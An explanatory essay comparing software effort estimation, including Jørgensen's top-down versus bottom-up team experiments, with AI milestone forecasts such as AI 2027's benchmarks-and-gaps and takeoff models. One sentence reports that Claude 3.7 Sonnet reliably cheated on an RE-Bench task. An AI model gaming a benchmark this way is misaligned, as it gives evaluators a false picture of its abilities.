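# What software effort estimation teaches about forecasting AI milestones by breaking them into parts

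## Bottom-up, trend and throughput forecasts

Software effort estimation means predicting how much work, time or money a software project will need. Companies use these predictions to price bids and set delivery dates, and researchers have compared them with the outcomes of finished projects for decades. Forecasting AI milestones is a newer practice that predicts dates, such as the year in which AI systems first do the whole of a programmer's job. The two practices share most of their techniques. Some forecasters list the advances that a milestone still requires and estimate each one, much as a project manager does with tasks. Others extend a measured trend or a rate of finished work instead. AI forecasting mostly lacks the comparison with outcomes, because few of its milestones have been reached.

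### One milestone, four forecasts

People have tried to date the full automation of coding at an AI company in several ways, which makes it a convenient example. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, call this milestone the automated coder and define it as the point at which the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. They write for the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a scenario of rapid AI progress.

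A bottom-up estimate divides the goal into parts, estimates each part and combines the results. Here the forecaster would ask what a coding AI still cannot do. Suppose the list has three entries: keeping a project on course for months, choosing between designs when no test can settle the matter, and noticing that the customer has asked for the wrong thing. If these take six, nine and twelve months to fix, one after the other, the total is 27 months, and a forecaster counting from December 2026 would name March 2029. (The timelines model that accompanied *AI 2027* had this general form, with a probability distribution for each part.)

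Trend extrapolation extends a measured series until it reaches a chosen level. Lifland and colleagues do this with coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's engineers. An uplift of 1 means no help, so they track the excess over 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. With present uplift U₀, required uplift U₁ and doubling time d, the wait is d × log₂((U₁ − 1)/(U₀ − 1)). Kokotajlo's median inputs in August 2026 were 2x, 20x and five months. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The doubling time affects the forecast much more than the required uplift does. Shortening it to 3.5 months, roughly what the group derived from staff surveys at the AI company Anthropic, cuts the wait to 15 months. Raising the required uplift from 20x to 32x instead adds less than four months.

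Throughput extrapolation divides the amount of work left by the rate at which similar items have been finished. If a company had 400 kinds of coding task, had already handed 250 to AI and was handing over ten more each month, the remaining 150 would take 15 months. The most similar published forecast is in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which extrapolated the changing share of Anthropic's research and development tasks at each level of automation. It arrived at late 2027 for a more demanding milestone, the superhuman AI researcher, at which a company would rather give up its human researchers than its AI ones. A throughput forecast depends heavily on what counts as finished. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard the group expects of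 employees. A forecaster who counted only tasks done to that standard would have no rate to extrapolate.

Reference-class forecasting bases a forecast on the outcomes of similar finished cases. It is the usual form of what software researchers call top-down estimation, which estimates the whole without dividing it into parts. Forecasters usually look at other cases to counter the planning fallacy, people's tendency to expect their own plan to go faster than similar plans did. One possible class for automated coding is the spread of earlier general-purpose technologies. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) cite the electrification of American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after first adoption. The same lag, counted from the early 2020s,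 gives a forecast of the 2040s to the 2060s. They also give two reasons why the class may be a poor one. Software reaches users through the cloud almost at once, and the lag concerns economic effects, which may appear long after a capability exists inside one company. A forecaster who picked a different class could easily get a date decades earlier.

### How to score an estimate

Scoring needs only the estimate, made beforehand, and the actual, which is what the work took. Suppose a developer has three tasks and gives each a median of 10 days, with an even chance of taking longer or shorter, and an 80% interval of 5 to 20 days, which should contain the outcome four times in five.

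| Task | Estimate (days) | 80% interval | Actual (days) | Inside the interval? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Database | 10 | 5–20 | 8 | Yes |
| User screens | 10 | 5–20 | 9 | Yes |
| Link to the payment system | 10 | 5–20 | 22 | No |
| Whole project | 30 | | 39 | |

The overrun is the actual minus the estimate, as a share of the estimate, which here is 9/30, or 30%. The relative error (MRE) is the absolute difference as a share of the *actual*, which is 9/39, or 23%. Overrun is negative when a project finishes early, while relative error doesn't show the direction of the miss. Relative error can't exceed 100% when the estimate is too low, but it has no upper limit when the estimate is too high. In an experiment that Jørgensen reports in *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, one team predicted 1,600 work-hours for a project that took 766, a relative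 error of 109%.

The hit rate is the share of stated ranges that contain the actual outcome, here two out of three. Three ranges are too few to judge calibration, but over many, a well-calibrated forecaster's 80% intervals should contain about 80% of outcomes. Jørgensen's seven teams each estimated two projects and gave, on average, an 86% chance that the actual effort would fall inside their range. It did in six of the fourteen cases, a hit rate of 43%. A hit rate means little without the width of the ranges, though. One team's range of 500 to 3,600 hours, with a most likely value of 960, contained the actual effort but was too wide to help anyone price a bid.

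The developer's interval of 5 to 20 days is deliberately lopsided, because no task takes less than zero days and some take many times longer than expected. Durations therefore tend to have a right-skewed distribution, with a long tail on the late side. The standard model is the lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the duration follows the normal bell curve. A task is then as likely to take more than twice the median as less than half of it. With a median m and a spread σ (about 0.54 in this example), the most likely value is m·e^(−σ²), or 7.5 days, and the mean is m·e^(σ²/2), or 11.6 days. Adding the means of the three tasks gives the project's mean, 34.7 days, but adding their medians doesn't give the project's median. If the tasks vary independently, the project will run past the planned 30 days about three times in five, even though each task is as likely to come in under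 its estimate as over.

Forecast dates for AI milestones are lopsided in the same way, which has confused readers. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to *AI 2027* explaining that 2027 had been their most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most work), and that their medians were somewhat later. The tail of late dates is long partly because the AI Futures Project expects growth in computing power and human research labour to slow in later years, so a milestone that isn't reached early can be delayed by many years.

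### Why software can serve as the test

The scores above require known outcomes, which software projects provide. Jørgensen gave his teams the specifications of two real projects, one just completed and the other nearly so, and compared their estimates with the 1,340 and 766 work-hours recorded. He picked projects with reliable effort data whose delivered product matched the specification, since an estimate for one product is a poor guide to the effort another needs. The company's original estimates had missed by about 7%, too low on one project and too high on the other. Jørgensen also found fifteen earlier studies that compared experts' estimates with those of formal models. Five favoured the experts, five favoured the models, and five found no difference, so the record is inconclusive.

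For AI, the broadest recent survey of methods is the RAND review. (Language models drafted most of its text, and the human researchers directed the work and checked the citations.) Sarma and colleagues sort forecasts by where the numbers come from:

- In surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023.
- On the forecasting platform Metaculus, the median for AGI fell from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026.
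- Compute-centric models ask when computing power will reach some anchor, such as the capacity of a human brain. The best known gave a median around 2050 when it appeared in 2020, and with updated inputs gives something near 2030.
- Trend extrapolations extend series such as the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate.

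This classification does not correspond to the one used here, because a survey respondent may arrive at a date by any of the four methods, or in a way they could not describe.

They point out that the field has no AGI forecasts whose outcome is known, so nobody can check whether forecasters who say 80% are right 80% of the time. Good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to AGI. They cite an analysis of 95 past predictions about AI timelines, in which experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from earlier predictions that had already failed. They rate trends in computing power and investment as highly robust signals, and specific dates as weak ones, which have no track record and are extremely sensitive to inputs. These ratings measure how consistent and independent the signals are, not how accurate they are. METR, an organisation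 that measures AI capabilities, gives an example of that sensitivity in *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). It complains that one of the 33 parameters in the AI Futures Project's model could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

Forecasters often revise their dates, but a revision doesn't show whether the old or new date is more accurate. For example, Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

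Some shorter forecasts can already be partly checked, and they have missed in both directions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judged that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, equivalent to a 54% schedule overrun. They later raised the figure to about 75%, a 33% overrun. Cotra (2026) describes progress that was faster than forecast in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026 Cotra forecast that the longest 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours, with a 20th-to-80th percentile range of 15 to 40 hours. By early March a new model had reached about 12 hours, up from five, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative. The 12-hour estimate had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, wider than the forecast's range. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in METR's November update,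 *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that measurement is becoming more difficult.

The trends also rest on less data than the number of published charts suggests. Costa (2026), in *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, audited public records for 62 AI systems and found only seven with both an estimate of training compute and a METR time horizon. Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from a single programme, run by METR. Errors in a shared set of tasks would affect all 52, so they provide much less evidence than 52 independent measurements would.

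### Adding, multiplying and counting

Bottom-up forecasts of AI differ in how they combine the parts. One method, used by project managers, is to add up the parts' durations to estimate when the whole will be finished. This assumes that the parts come one after another. If separate teams worked on the three gaps from the earlier example at the same time, the wait would be 12 months, the time needed for the slowest, instead of 27.

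Multiplying probabilities addresses a different question, whether something will happen by a given date. Suppose automated coding by 2030 requires that chip supply keeps growing, that investors keep paying, that training methods extend to months-long work and that no government stops the effort. If each condition has an 80% chance of holding, given that the ones before it hold, the chance that all four hold is 41%. The forecaster also has to decide which conditions to include. The AI Futures Project now leaves out the one about governments by forecasting what would happen if development went as fast as technically feasible.

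Some people count missing discoveries instead. Yann LeCun, an AI researcher whose position Sarma and colleagues summarise, argues that language models lack world models, sensory grounding and the capacity for planning. To turn such a list into a date, a forecaster needs a rate of discovery. At one every four years, for example, three discoveries would take twelve years. LeCun's own estimate of several years if not a decade, with a long tail, is not calculated this way. It is hard to see where a trustworthy rate would come from, because there is little agreement on what counts as one discovery.

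A missing task makes the summed duration too short, a missing condition makes the product of the probabilities too high, and a missing discovery makes the forecast date too early. Listing an unnecessary part has the opposite effect.

### Errors of decomposition and errors of judgment

Those mistakes may not be caused by breaking a goal into parts, because a forecaster who never lists the parts may overlook the same work and guess too low for the whole. Some errors plainly occur either way. Jørgensen's teams had the same 43% hit rate whether they estimated by parts or as a whole.

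Trend forecasts also depend on judgment. The AI Futures Project had two estimates of the present coding uplift. A METR study found 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low, and an Anthropic staff survey averaged 4x, which the AI Futures Project thought was probably too high. Kokotajlo settled on 2x. With the other inputs unchanged, the wait is 33 months starting from 1.2x and 13 months starting from 4x.

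The question from here on is which errors come from decomposition itself and which affect any forecast made by judgment. A single forecast can't separate them. The *AI 2027* timelines model gave December 2028 for its superhuman coder, a milestone similar to the automated coder but somewhat stronger. Lifland set a later median, 2030, to allow for unknown problems with the model. In August 2026 Lifland still thought 2030 looked closer to the truth. By November, Lifland and colleagues all expected even the superhuman AI researcher in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. If they are right, the model's date was too late and Lifland's adjustment moved it further from the truth. Only repeated estimates of the same work, made with and without decomposition and checked against what happened, could show whether the fault lay in the parts or in the general caution Lifland added.

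## How AI 2027 divided a milestone into required advances

The December 2028 date came from a bottom-up model called benchmarks and gaps. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), published alongside *AI 2027*, presents the model together with estimates from FutureSearch, a forecasting company whose staff put their own numbers into the same structure. The milestone is the superhuman coder, an AI system that does coding tasks but does not have to decide which experiments to run. To meet the definition, a company must be able to use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, with each agent finishing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

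The forecasting model starts from a benchmark that AI systems had not yet mastered. The forecasters estimate when an AI will master it, list what that AI would still lack, and estimate how long each missing ability will take to develop.

### The starting point

The benchmark is RE-Bench, a set of automatically scored AI research tasks from METR, such as making a piece of code run faster. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven tasks, leaving out one that an AI could pass by luck and one on which Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated. People who worked for eight hours scored a median of 0.66, and the best AI result in early 2025 was about 0.6. The forecasters defined saturation as a score of 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average.

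To estimate the date of saturation, AI 2027 fitted an S-shaped logistic curve to the record scores, L/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))), where L is the ceiling, k the steepness and t₀ the date at which the score reaches half the ceiling. Scores from the lower half of such a curve are very little help in estimating where it will level off, so AI 2027 assumed a ceiling of about 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.25. The fitted curve reached 1.5, the score that counted as saturation, sometime in 2026. Moving the ceiling by 0.25 shifted that date by only about half a year, but the effect is this small only when the ceiling is well above 1.5. A curve with a ceiling of 1.5 or lower would never reach saturation.

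The simulation took its starting date from the forecasters' judgment rather than from this curve, even though the curve was fitted to real data. Lifland and FutureSearch gave a range of September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic gave August 2025 to November 2026. The forecasters thought the curve was slightly too fast because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025.

### Seven gaps

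An AI that saturates RE-Bench can do self-contained tasks that have a clear score. Lifland and Jurkovic listed seven gaps between such an AI and the superhuman coder, and defined a milestone that marks the end of each gap. Each milestone includes the requirements of the one before and adds a difficulty, so an AI can't reach them out of order, and the forecasters could add up the times between them. The table gives the median estimate for each gap in months of progress at the 2024 rate, with the 80% interval in brackets.

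| Gap | What the AI must newly handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time horizon | Coding projects of about a month, with clear instructions and tests | 18 (2–144) | 16 (1–125) | 12.7 (1.7–48) | METR's trend and judgment |
| Engineering complexity | Files totalling over 500,000 lines of code | 3 (0.5–18) | 3 (0.5–18) | 11 (2.4–33.9) | Rough extrapolation |
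| Feedback loops | Vague goals, with no tests provided | 6 (0.8–45) | 3 (0.5–18) | 18.3 (1.7–58) | Mostly judgment |
| Parallel projects | Several codebases that work together | 1.4 (0.5–4) | 1.2 (0.5–3) | 2 (0.7–5.3) | Judgment |
| Specialisation | The exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 (0.5–6) | 0.4 (0.1–2) | 2.4 (0.5–4.7) | Judgment |
| Cost and speed | 30 times as many agents as engineers, each 30 times as fast | 6.9 (1–48) | 6 (1–36) | 13.5 (4.5–36) | Price trends and judgment |
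| Other gaps | Anything the list has missed | 5.5 (1–30) | 3 (0.5–18) | 14.7 (2–58.8) | Judgment |

Lifland and Jurkovic had their best data for the time horizon and for cost and speed, and they say they estimated the rest much less rigorously. Yet the time-horizon gap depends on three judgments. The first is the length of task the AI must complete 80% of the time. They used a range of 8 to 1,000 working hours, with a middle value of about 90. The second is the length it could already manage at saturation, which Lifland put at 0.5 to 15 hours, with a middle value of 2.7. Going from 2.7 hours to 90 takes about five doublings. The third is the time per doubling. METR had measured seven months over 2019–2025 and three and a half months since 2024. The forecasters chose four and a half months for early 2025, then lowered it to three for the period after saturation by combining several adjustments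 intuitively. Five doublings at three months each take 15 months. The simulation drew all three values from their ranges and let the doublings speed up or slow down, which gave Lifland's estimate of 18 months.

For cost and speed, Lifland used measured falls in the price of a given level of AI performance to estimate that a 30-fold reduction would take between 0.35 and 1.5 years. Lifland widened the range to 0.2 to 3 years because of doubts about speed, and then to 0.1 to 4 years "for good measure". The second change was meant to express more uncertainty, but it also lowered the median from 9.3 months to 6.9. This happened because the model treats each gap as lognormal, so the median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the interval, √(low × high). The 6.9 figure uses the range as rounded in the table, 1 to 48 months.

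Jurkovic's estimate for feedback loops followed a similar pattern. Jurkovic estimated roughly 6 to 12 months from how much AI scores on RE-Bench improve when the system can make many attempts and keep the best. A comparison of tidy and messy tasks in METR's data suggested about seven months for the longer tasks. But Jurkovic also thought that training on easily scored tasks might carry over well to vaguer ones, and set the interval at 0.5 to 18 months. Its median is 3 months, half the low end of the original RE-Bench estimate.

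The three sets of medians are closest on the time horizon and differ about sixfold on feedback loops. In *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast*, Schwarz, one of the FutureSearch forecasters, calls feedback loops the biggest disagreement. Schwarz argues that if a task takes a person six months, building an AI to do it can hardly take much less than six months, because researchers need that long to produce examples or check the results. Lifland expected that an AI that could finish long projects with tests would already have learned most of what it needs for projects without them. But Lifland also admitted to being repeatedly surprised that progress on easily checked tasks had so little real-world effect, which gives Schwarz's argument some support.

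Lifland and FutureSearch disagreed about large codebases for a related reason. Lifland treated the extra code as equivalent to two more doublings of task length, or six months, and halved that to three because nothing else would be getting harder at the same time. FutureSearch doubted that the trend would extend that far. They thought a 20,000-line change to a 500,000-line codebase was a different kind of work, and that companies might first have to generate training examples for it.

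The last row is an allowance for unknown unknowns, the work that none of the forecasters had thought of, rather than an advance. Lifland and Jurkovic give no reasoning for their 5.5 and 3 months, although Lifland's figure is larger than three of the six named gaps. Schwarz names communication among agents as a leading candidate for FutureSearch's 14.7 months. The agents would have to agree on an approach, divide the work and combine the results. If the other forecasters had thought of this, the table might have had an eighth row.

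The forecasters then made a second adjustment, for factors outside the model. FutureSearch moved its median from January 2032 to November 2033, citing possible government intervention, possible setbacks at AI companies and the chance that those companies would not prioritize coding. Jurkovic moved from 2027 to 2028.

### From gaps to dates

Each run of the simulation draws a size for every gap and adds them up. The draws have a correlation of 0.7, so a run with one large gap will usually have others. Lifland's seven medians sum to 42.5 months and FutureSearch's to 74.6. The median of the total is higher than the sum of the medians, as with the developer's three tasks.

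The total is in months of progress at the 2024 rate, and the forecasters expected AI to speed up progress. They assumed better algorithms supplied half of progress in 2024 and growing computing power the other half. AI assistance speeds up only the algorithmic half. Jurkovic expected algorithmic research to go 5.5 times as fast as without AI by the time the superhuman coder arrived, and Lifland expected 8.5 times. Lifland's figure would make overall progress (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75, times as fast as in 2024. The simulation raises the speedup gradually as the AI crosses the gaps. It also halves the growth of computing power from 2029 and slows the human contribution if no superhuman coder has arrived by about 2028.

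Finally, the forecasters subtracted the lag before a company releases a model, because the milestone concerns a company's internal models but benchmark scores come from public ones. They put this lag at 0.25 to 6 months, with a median of about 1.2 months.

The April 2025 medians were 2027 for Jurkovic, December 2028 for Lifland and January 2032 for FutureSearch. The 80% intervals were very wide, with Lifland's running from December 2025 to after 2050. 2027 was among the most likely single years in all three forecasts.

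Lifland revised the model in May 2025, after suggestions from a reader, Peter Johnson, and the median moved to March 2030. The largest change added eight months by better accounting for diminishing returns, the tendency of each software improvement to need more research than the last. Slower projected growth in labour and computing power added about six months more. Only two changes affected the size of a gap, and they moved the median by about a month each, in opposite directions.

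A coding error had a similar effect. The forecasters meant the speedup's excess over 1 to grow exponentially between the present and the superhuman coder. If the speedup is 1.1 now and 8.5 at the end, the excess grows from 0.1 to 7.5. Halfway through the work, the speedup should then be 1 + 0.1 × √75, or 1.87. The code left out the subtraction and calculated 1.1 × √(8.5/1.1), or 3.06, so overall progress at that point was about 2.0 times the 2024 rate instead of 1.4. In December 2025 Lifland and Jurkovic added a note to their forecast disclosing the error, which had made the median about nine months too early. The AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* credits titotal, a pseudonymous critic, with finding it. The group also conceded problems in how it had joined the RE-Bench and time-horizon parts. A separate note corrects Lifland's reasoning about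 cost and speed, which should have given 0.7 or 1.9 years, depending on the data, instead of 6.9 months.

Most of these errors would have arisen without any list of gaps. The exception is the cost and speed error, which was a mistake in estimating one of the gaps. Lifland and Jurkovic also published a simpler forecast that used the same speedups but extended METR's time-horizon trend straight to the superhuman coder. The May changes moved Lifland's median by 18 months in that forecast and by 15 months in the benchmarks and gaps version. Together with the fix to the coding error, they moved his median in the simpler forecast from August 2027 to November 2029.

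### From superhuman coder to superintelligence

In the companion *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) assume that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, and divide the remaining path to artificial superintelligence into three milestones. A superhuman AI researcher does everything the best human AI researcher does, 30 times as fast and in more copies. A superintelligent AI researcher surpasses the best human by twice the margin that separates the best from the median researcher at the company. Artificial superintelligence has a comparable lead over human professionals in every cognitive task.

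For each step, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need without AI help and with a fixed supply of computing power. It then divides that time by the speedup that AI provides.

| Next milestone | Human-only time | Speedup during the step | Calendar time | Median date (80% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 3.4 years | 5 to 25 | 0.3 years | July 2027 (March 2027–March 2028) |
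| Superintelligent AI researcher | 19 years | 25 to 250 | 0.3 years | November 2027 (May 2027–2034) |
| Artificial superintelligence | 95 years | 250 to 2,000 | 0.16 years | April 2028 (June 2027–after 2100) |

The speedup rises during each step, so the human-only years can't simply be divided by a single number. If the speedup grows exponentially from a to b as the work proceeds, a step of T human-only years takes T × (1/a − 1/b)/ln(b/a) calendar years. For the second step, that is 19 × (0.04 − 0.004)/2.3, or 0.3 years. Calculated this way, about 117 years of human-only work take roughly one calendar year.

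Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would already be a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, they expected the step from one to the other to take a median of four years. It would take less time if the AI only needed new training environments and more if it needed a scientific advance. Their median across all cases is about 3.4 years, the figure Steve Newman uses in *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl’s Law*.

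The 19-year figure assumes diminishing returns, with each doubling of total research effort improving the AI's research ability by the same factor. Suppose it takes 10 years of human effort to automate a median researcher and 5 more to match the best one. Total effort has then grown by a factor of 1.5. The next gap is twice as wide, so effort must grow by 1.5 twice over, from 15 years to 33.75, which takes about 19 more years. The result depends heavily on the 5-year estimate; if it were 10, the same formula would give 60 years. For the last step, AI 2027 assumed a jump about one and a half times as large as the previous one, and the simulation gave 95 years, with an 80% interval from 2.4 years to a million. AI 2027 considered the upper end probably too high.

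The speedup estimates have even weaker support. For a superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed how much it would help in several ways, such as letting a company run smaller experiments or waste less computing power, and multiplied the guesses. The product was 5.8, which they lowered to 5. When they did the same for the superhuman researcher, the product was 417, which they dropped because it "feels too high". Two other methods, which relied on small surveys of AI researchers, gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. In one of those surveys, five current or former employees of leading AI companies considered a similar situation, with 30 fast AI copies of every colleague. When asked directly, the employees expected progress to go about 5 times as fast on average, but their estimates for the separate sources of speedup multiplied to about 14.

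In both cases the parts came to much more than the whole, which is awkward for a forecast by parts. Nobody knows which figure is right, because no one has observed a superhuman researcher. But Kokotajlo and Lifland trusted the direct answers more, and noted that the 417 was a reason to suspect the 5 was too high as well. The last two speedups extend the first two. The surveyed researchers thought that a company's best staff chose experiments about 3.25 times as well as its median staff. Two such jumps multiply the speedup by about ten, from 25 to 250, and a rough guess that the final step multiplies it by another eight gives 2,000. The simulation treats all four speedups as exact, so even those wide intervals leave out a major source of uncertainty.

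### Why the forecasters divided the problem

Lifland put more weight on benchmarks and gaps than on the simpler trend version because the trend version used a single number to account for vague goals, huge codebases and everything else in the table. Lifland thought that an AI able to complete six-month tasks from real work would be enough for a superhuman coder. But METR's tasks are tidier than real work, and the people who set the human times were not the best in their field. To allow for this, Lifland raised the required time horizon from six months to ten years, with an 80% interval from one month to 1,200 years. Listing the gaps at least let a reader see what the forecasters were allowing for.

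The second argument is that the evidence is too thin to support a forecast by extrapolation alone. Notes added to both forecasts in December 2025 acknowledge a heavy reliance on intuition and call it unavoidable given the limited evidence. The AI Futures Project argues that people must make decisions that depend on AI timelines anyway, and that intuition combined with an explicit model is better than intuition by itself. A published model also gives critics something specific to correct, and the group paid titotal and Johnson $500 each for their corrections.

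Dividing a forecast into explicit parts can help forecasters find out why they disagree. FutureSearch's median was about three years later than Lifland's, and Schwarz could trace the difference to four rows of the table: engineering complexity, feedback loops, cost and speed, and the unknowns. Anyone who disagrees about one row can change its number and run the simulation again. Schwarz thinks this may be the best feature of such forecasts, but concedes that working inside a model makes it hard to consider every factor.

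Updating the parts as evidence arrives is difficult. Lifland and Jurkovic defined every gap by a measurable milestone, but in April 2025 no benchmark existed for detecting when an AI had reached one. New measurements could correct estimates of the saturation date or the doubling time, but could help much less with estimates of feedback loops, where the forecasters disagreed most.

The list changed its makers' forecasts, moving one later and another earlier. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because the benchmarks-and-gaps argument was convincing. Lifland's had moved from 2035 to 2032 in December 2024, partly because early versions of the timelines model gave earlier dates than Lifland expected.

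In December 2025 the AI Futures Project replaced both forecasts with a single model, which extrapolates METR's time horizons instead of adding up gaps (*AI Futures Model*, 2025). The new model's date for the full automation of coding was about three to five years later than the old timelines model's, mainly because the project assumed that AI would speed up research less before then.

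## Estimating by parts and as a whole: the software experiments

The AI Futures Project stopped adding up gaps in December 2025, and no outcome yet shows whether this improved its forecasts. Software researchers can compare estimates made by parts and as a whole on a smaller scale. They give people the specification of a real project, collect both kinds of estimate, and check them against the hours the work took. Before running the experiment with seven teams, Jørgensen found only two earlier such comparisons, and their results conflicted.

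### Seven teams and two projects

Jørgensen paid the Norwegian branch of a large IT consultancy for the teams' time. Each team had an experienced project manager and one or two developers, none of whom knew anything about the two projects. The larger project had taken 1,340 work-hours and the smaller one 766. Four teams estimated the larger project by parts and then the smaller one as a whole. The other three used the methods in the opposite order, and no team estimated the same project twice.

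A team making a bottom-up estimate had about 90 minutes to fill in the company's standard list of activities, which included administration, design, programming, testing and installation. A team making a top-down estimate had about an hour, and Jørgensen told it to compare the project with earlier ones, without dividing it into activities. Members could phone colleagues or search the company's database of finished projects, but the database was so awkward to search that no team found a similar project in it, and they had to rely on memory.

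Teams 1 to 4 estimated the larger project by parts (bottom-up), and teams 5 to 7 did the same for the smaller one. On the larger project, the mean relative error was 23% for the bottom-up estimates and 45% for the top-down ones. On the smaller project, it was 31% for bottom-up and 55% for top-down.

| Team | Error by parts | Error as a whole | Similar projects recalled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
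| 1 | 43% | 75% | None |
| 2 | 21% | 25% | None |
| 3 | 14% | 12% | Two |
| 4 | 12% | 109% | One, but not its effort |
| 5 | 52% | 64% | None |
| 6 | 1% | 60% | One, but not its effort |
| 7 | 40% | 12% | Three |

Five of the seven teams were more accurate when they estimated by parts. The two exceptions, teams 3 and 7, were the only ones that remembered similar projects and knew how many hours those had taken. When estimating as a whole, these two teams each missed by 12%, while the other five missed by 67% on average.

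The precedents seem to explain why Teams 3 and 7 did best when estimating the work as a whole. These teams don't appear to have been better estimators in general, since they missed by 27% on average when working by parts, and the other five teams missed by 26%. With only two teams, though, the result could be chance. If precedents made no difference, the two teams that had them would still come out as the best two about once in 21 times. Jørgensen also noticed the pattern afterwards and had not set out to test it.

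### What the teams talked about

Jørgensen filmed the discussions and transcribed them, producing about 180 pages of text. Teams working top-down spent 19% of their discussion looking for similar projects, but they had great difficulty judging whether an old project was bigger or smaller than the new one because the company had no standard measure of size. They compared the number of user screens and interfaces instead, and often gave up without reaching a conclusion.

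When the search failed, most teams broke the rules by estimating some of the programming work or looking for similar parts, then settling on a total by gut feeling. Several of the top-down estimates were therefore unfinished bottom-up ones. The 67% error reflects how people estimate when they have nothing to compare with, more than it reflects the accuracy of comparison.

People who find a precedent may still use it badly. Jørgensen's *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* covers a study in which 25 students estimated 19 projects. The students were good at picking similar past projects but did not adjust enough for the differences. The best estimates came from having the students choose the precedent and then using a simple formula to scale its effort for size. This fits Jørgensen's conclusion from the seven teams that a project twice as large as the new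 one is already a poor guide for someone estimating by judgment.

Working by parts had a different benefit, in that teams spent more of their discussion trying to understand the specification (49%, compared with 31% when they worked top-down). Some teams went through the activities in the order they would be carried out, while others estimated the programming first and added the rest as percentages of it. Neither order was noticeably more accurate.

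But the teams rarely explained how they arrived at the hours for a part. In *The "Magic Step" of Judgment-Based Software Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen returned to the same transcripts, which contain more than 500 separate estimates. About 80% of the discussions that produced a number included no description of how it was reached. About 5% used a simple rule, such as six hours for a simple user screen, and another 5% made a comparison with earlier work. One project leader multiplied 14 hours by eight user screens to get 112, then proposed 100, and the developer agreed. Jørgensen also examined written descriptions of how people had estimated 52 other projects, and about 60% did not include how they arrived at their numbers.

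A reader can therefore check whether a list of parts is complete, but usually can't check the numbers given for the parts. This also applies to the *AI 2027* gaps model, where most rows of the table were based mainly on judgment. Splitting the work replaces one large guess with several smaller ones, which only helps if people can guess the parts better than the whole.

### Did the set-up favour bottom-up?

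The experiment favored the bottom-up method in some ways. Every participant had estimated by parts before, but most had little practice with the top-down method. The bottom-up discussions were also half an hour longer. A searchable database might have supplied more precedents. Jørgensen warns against applying the accuracy figures to larger projects, vaguer specifications or teams with more time.

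Jørgensen ran no significance tests, because the teams and projects were not a random sample from any defined population. He wanted to learn when each method works rather than which is better overall.

A less obvious problem is that ten of the fourteen estimates were too high. Both projects were smaller than most of the company's work, and estimators who are unsure tend to guess closer to the project size they are used to. People who list activities tend to forget some, which lowers the total and makes an estimate that would otherwise be too high more accurate. This may have happened on the smaller project, where bottom-up estimates averaged 999 hours and top-down estimates averaged 1,191, while the actual figure was 766.

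It can't explain the result on the larger project, where the two averages were almost identical, at 1,406 and 1,413 hours, and both were close to the actual 1,340. The top-down estimates did worse because they varied more between teams, from 540 to 2,200 hours, compared with 1,054 to 1,920 for the bottom-up ones.

### Students and web developers

In one of the two earlier comparisons, *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*, Connolly and Dean (1997) ran two experiments in which advanced programming students predicted how long they would take to write particular programs. The students estimated both the entire project and its subtasks. Decomposition improved accuracy in one experiment and made no difference in the other. Some groups of estimates were too optimistic and others too pessimistic. Connolly and Dean suggest that the best level of detail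 may depend on the task, the person and how the researcher asks the question.

Research outside software offers a partial explanation for these mixed results. According to Jørgensen's review, several studies found that decomposition helps people estimate quantities they are very unsure about, but not ones they already know fairly well. AI milestones are clearly of the first kind, which is a reason to divide them, provided the forecaster knows more about the parts than about the whole.

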